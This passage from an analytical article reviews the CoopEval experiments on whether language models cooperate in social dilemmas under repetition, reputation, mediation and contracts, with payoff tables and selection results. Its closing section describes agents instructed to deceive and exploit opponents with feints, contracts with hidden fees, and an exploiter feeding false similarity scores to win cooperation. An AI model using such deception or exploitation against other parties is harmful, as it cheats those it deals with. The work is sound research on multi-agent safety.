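- With repetition, players follow the grim strategy.
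- With reputation, players follow a standing norm and defect against anyone in bad standing.
- With mediation, the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. Otherwise it defects on behalf of those who did.
- With a contract, anyone who cooperates collects a payment from each of the others that is larger than the gain from defecting. If all cooperate, the payments cancel out.

Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The proof for reputation requires the extended version with unlimited history. With only the last few rounds visible, as in the experiments, the researchers prove a weaker result, a Nash equilibrium in which players might not want to carry out the threat.

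Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under every remedy, because a player gains nothing by signing, delegating or cooperating alone. Under the single-proposer contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, by contrast, every equilibrium gives the group its best total. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the models will cooperate, and since it covers all four remedies, it gives no reason to expect one to do better than another.

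### Contracts led because of one game

The models' average scores differed widely. The individual columns rescale the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game:

| Remedy | Donation game | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
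| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two scored within 0.05 of each other, and repetition beat both in the trust game.

The public goods game is the only one with three players and the closest to a shared resource. If a mediator contributes only when all three players delegate to it, one player who stays out prevents it from contributing for the others. If each player delegates 80 per cent of the time, two players both delegate in 64 per cent of games, but three all delegate in only 51 per cent. A signed contract avoids this problem because it rewards each contributor whatever the others do.

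The quality of the proposals mattered too. Delegating to a proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89 per cent of the time in the donation and trust games, but much less often in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen also often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote. In the public goods game, by contrast, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the other players did.

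Contracts did less well in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Players in this game have no reason to defect if their partner cooperates, and the best outcome gives each player a payoff of 5. The average payoff was 4.96 with basic reputation but 4.33 with contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen did poorly. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

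### Why reputation lagged

In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time in the first round with reputation, before anyone had a record. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions, because those agents keep meeting new partners.

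They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their explanations for their choices, more often than under any other remedy. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models find some remedies easier to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. A record of past games leaves the model to work out what the partner will do and how to respond.

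The extended version gave models more of the information they needed in theory, but scored lower in all four dilemmas. This may mean that they couldn't use the longer histories, though the evidence is mixed. When the researchers shortened the histories in the donation game from three rounds to two, the extended version did slightly better than the basic one. In the same game, reputation worked best when another round was least likely. An agent that weighed the incentives would have cooperated less under those conditions, so the models probably weren't following the equilibrium strategy.

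Tewolde also points out that these models had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. In the gossip experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where cooperation was much higher, models read reports that already praised or criticised the donor. CoopEval's low scores are therefore stronger evidence against showing models raw histories than against reputation in general.

### Selection removes the erratic models

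The averages above assume that all six configurations are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also used 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to whichever model earns more. They could not do this for reputation because the models had no fixed match-ups in that setting.

| Remedy | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
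| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

When there was no remedy, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Adding a remedy made selection favour models that cooperated reliably, and the three remedies ended up almost equal. Some models did well at first only because of which other models were in the population. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest score and ended with the second-lowest.

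This result is more encouraging than the simulations of Willis and colleagues, where imitation spread selfish strategies through large groups. But selection here was limited to six configurations, none built to exploit the others, and groups had at most three players.

### Who gained from the contracts

Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.557. CoopEval's contracts apply the same payment to every player who takes the same action, so a drafter cannot write in a fee for itself. If everyone cooperates, the payments cancel and each player scores exactly 1. A model can score above 1 only in games where the players acted differently.

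Rescaling the payoffs for each game shows where the gains and losses arose:

| Model | Donation game | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.138 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.778 |
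| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.31 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.450 |

Claude's low average comes from the public goods game. In the other three games it averaged 0.85, ahead of GPT-5.2. The wide margin of error on its overall score, 0.289, also reflects the gap between that game and the rest.

Even within the public goods game, most of Claude's loss may come from a single repeat. Claude averaged 0.846 points there over three repeats, with a standard error of 0.624. Those figures fit two repeats at about 1.47, close to the 1.5 points from full cooperation, and one at about −0.40. A player can't earn less than 0.5 from the game itself, so Claude would have had to make large contract payments in that repeat. The figures for Qwen and both versions of Gemini fit two ordinary repeats and one very profitable one. The average across all six models barely changed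 between repeats, so Claude's loss was mostly a transfer to other models.

Payments could be very large. One contract in the published prompts pays 18 points for action A0 and charges 3 for A1. In the donation game, where A0 means cooperating, a difference of 2 points between the two would be enough to make defection unprofitable, but this contract creates a difference of 21. The excess doesn't matter if everyone cooperates, but if one player defects even once, it ends up with −18 and its partner with 21. A few games like this could account for Claude's bad repeat.

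Claude's behaviour in those games is less clear. It may have withheld contributions under a sound contract and paid the penalties, or contributed under a badly drafted contract that charged contributors. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which favours the second explanation. Under a sound contract, a cooperator collects penalties instead of paying them.

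The published prompts also include a proposal that charges 6 points for A0 and pays 11 for A1. Under that contract, a player in the donation game who cooperated while its partner defected would end up with −17 points, and the partner with 20. But only about 6 per cent of the contracts proposed in the public goods game failed to make contributing a safe choice, so such losses could have occurred only rarely.

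Tewolde and colleagues add that Claude's problem usually disappeared once selection had made models that sometimes defect, such as GPT-4o and Qwen, less common. In the public goods game, however, Claude's payoff after selection was 1.153, with a standard error of 0.347. This is consistent with two repeats at 1.5 and one at about 0.46. In the low-scoring repeat, Claude would still have been losing to the models that survived, so partners that sometimes defect may not fully explain its problem.

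Other models' lapses are a better explanation for Gemini's gains. GPT-4o sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable, even when it had worked out which action was best. A sound contract compensates whoever kept to the agreement for each such lapse. GPT-4o and Qwen had the lowest scores in the trust game and the traveller's dilemma, where Gemini without reasoning scored above 1. After selection, the average for Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.138 to 0.999, as expected if its extra points had come from partners that were no longer common.

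Skill at drafting contracts doesn't seem to explain who gained either. In the trust game, 83 per cent of Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models, yet both versions of Gemini earned more. In their written reasoning, the models almost never expressed a wish to outdo the other players. For contracts, however, the researchers analysed only the reasoning behind the final move, not the drafting or voting, and the version of Gemini without reasoning produced none. On balance, Gemini's extra points look more like unplanned gains from other models' mistakes than the result of exploitation.

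### Attacks still to be tested

CoopEval's contracts are safer than many that agents might sign in practice. Every player faces the same terms and can veto them, and the program collects all payments. The results show that models can use such contracts to cooperate, but not whether they would spot a fee hidden in a longer agreement.

The base games also last only one round and have no stock that shrinks when players take too much. The researchers ran each combination three times and rely on averages across many match-ups, but one unusual repeat can still distort a model's score, as apparently happened with Claude. They also tested only one version each of repetition, mediation and contracts, and two of reputation, so a different design could change the ranking.

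Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative agents as ongoing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran a similar test of a remedy that CoopEval leaves out. Agents running Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them, and the programs could read each other's code before playing. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and some had instructions to deceive. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

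This transparency may give less protection when one side is better at reading code. All the agents in that experiment used the same model. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Even the best model, o4-mini, was wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

Tewolde reports a newer experiment in which agents are told how similar their partner's decisions are to their own. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but arbitrary scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful comparison. An exploiter able to supply a false score could therefore win cooperation without building a reputation or signing a contract.
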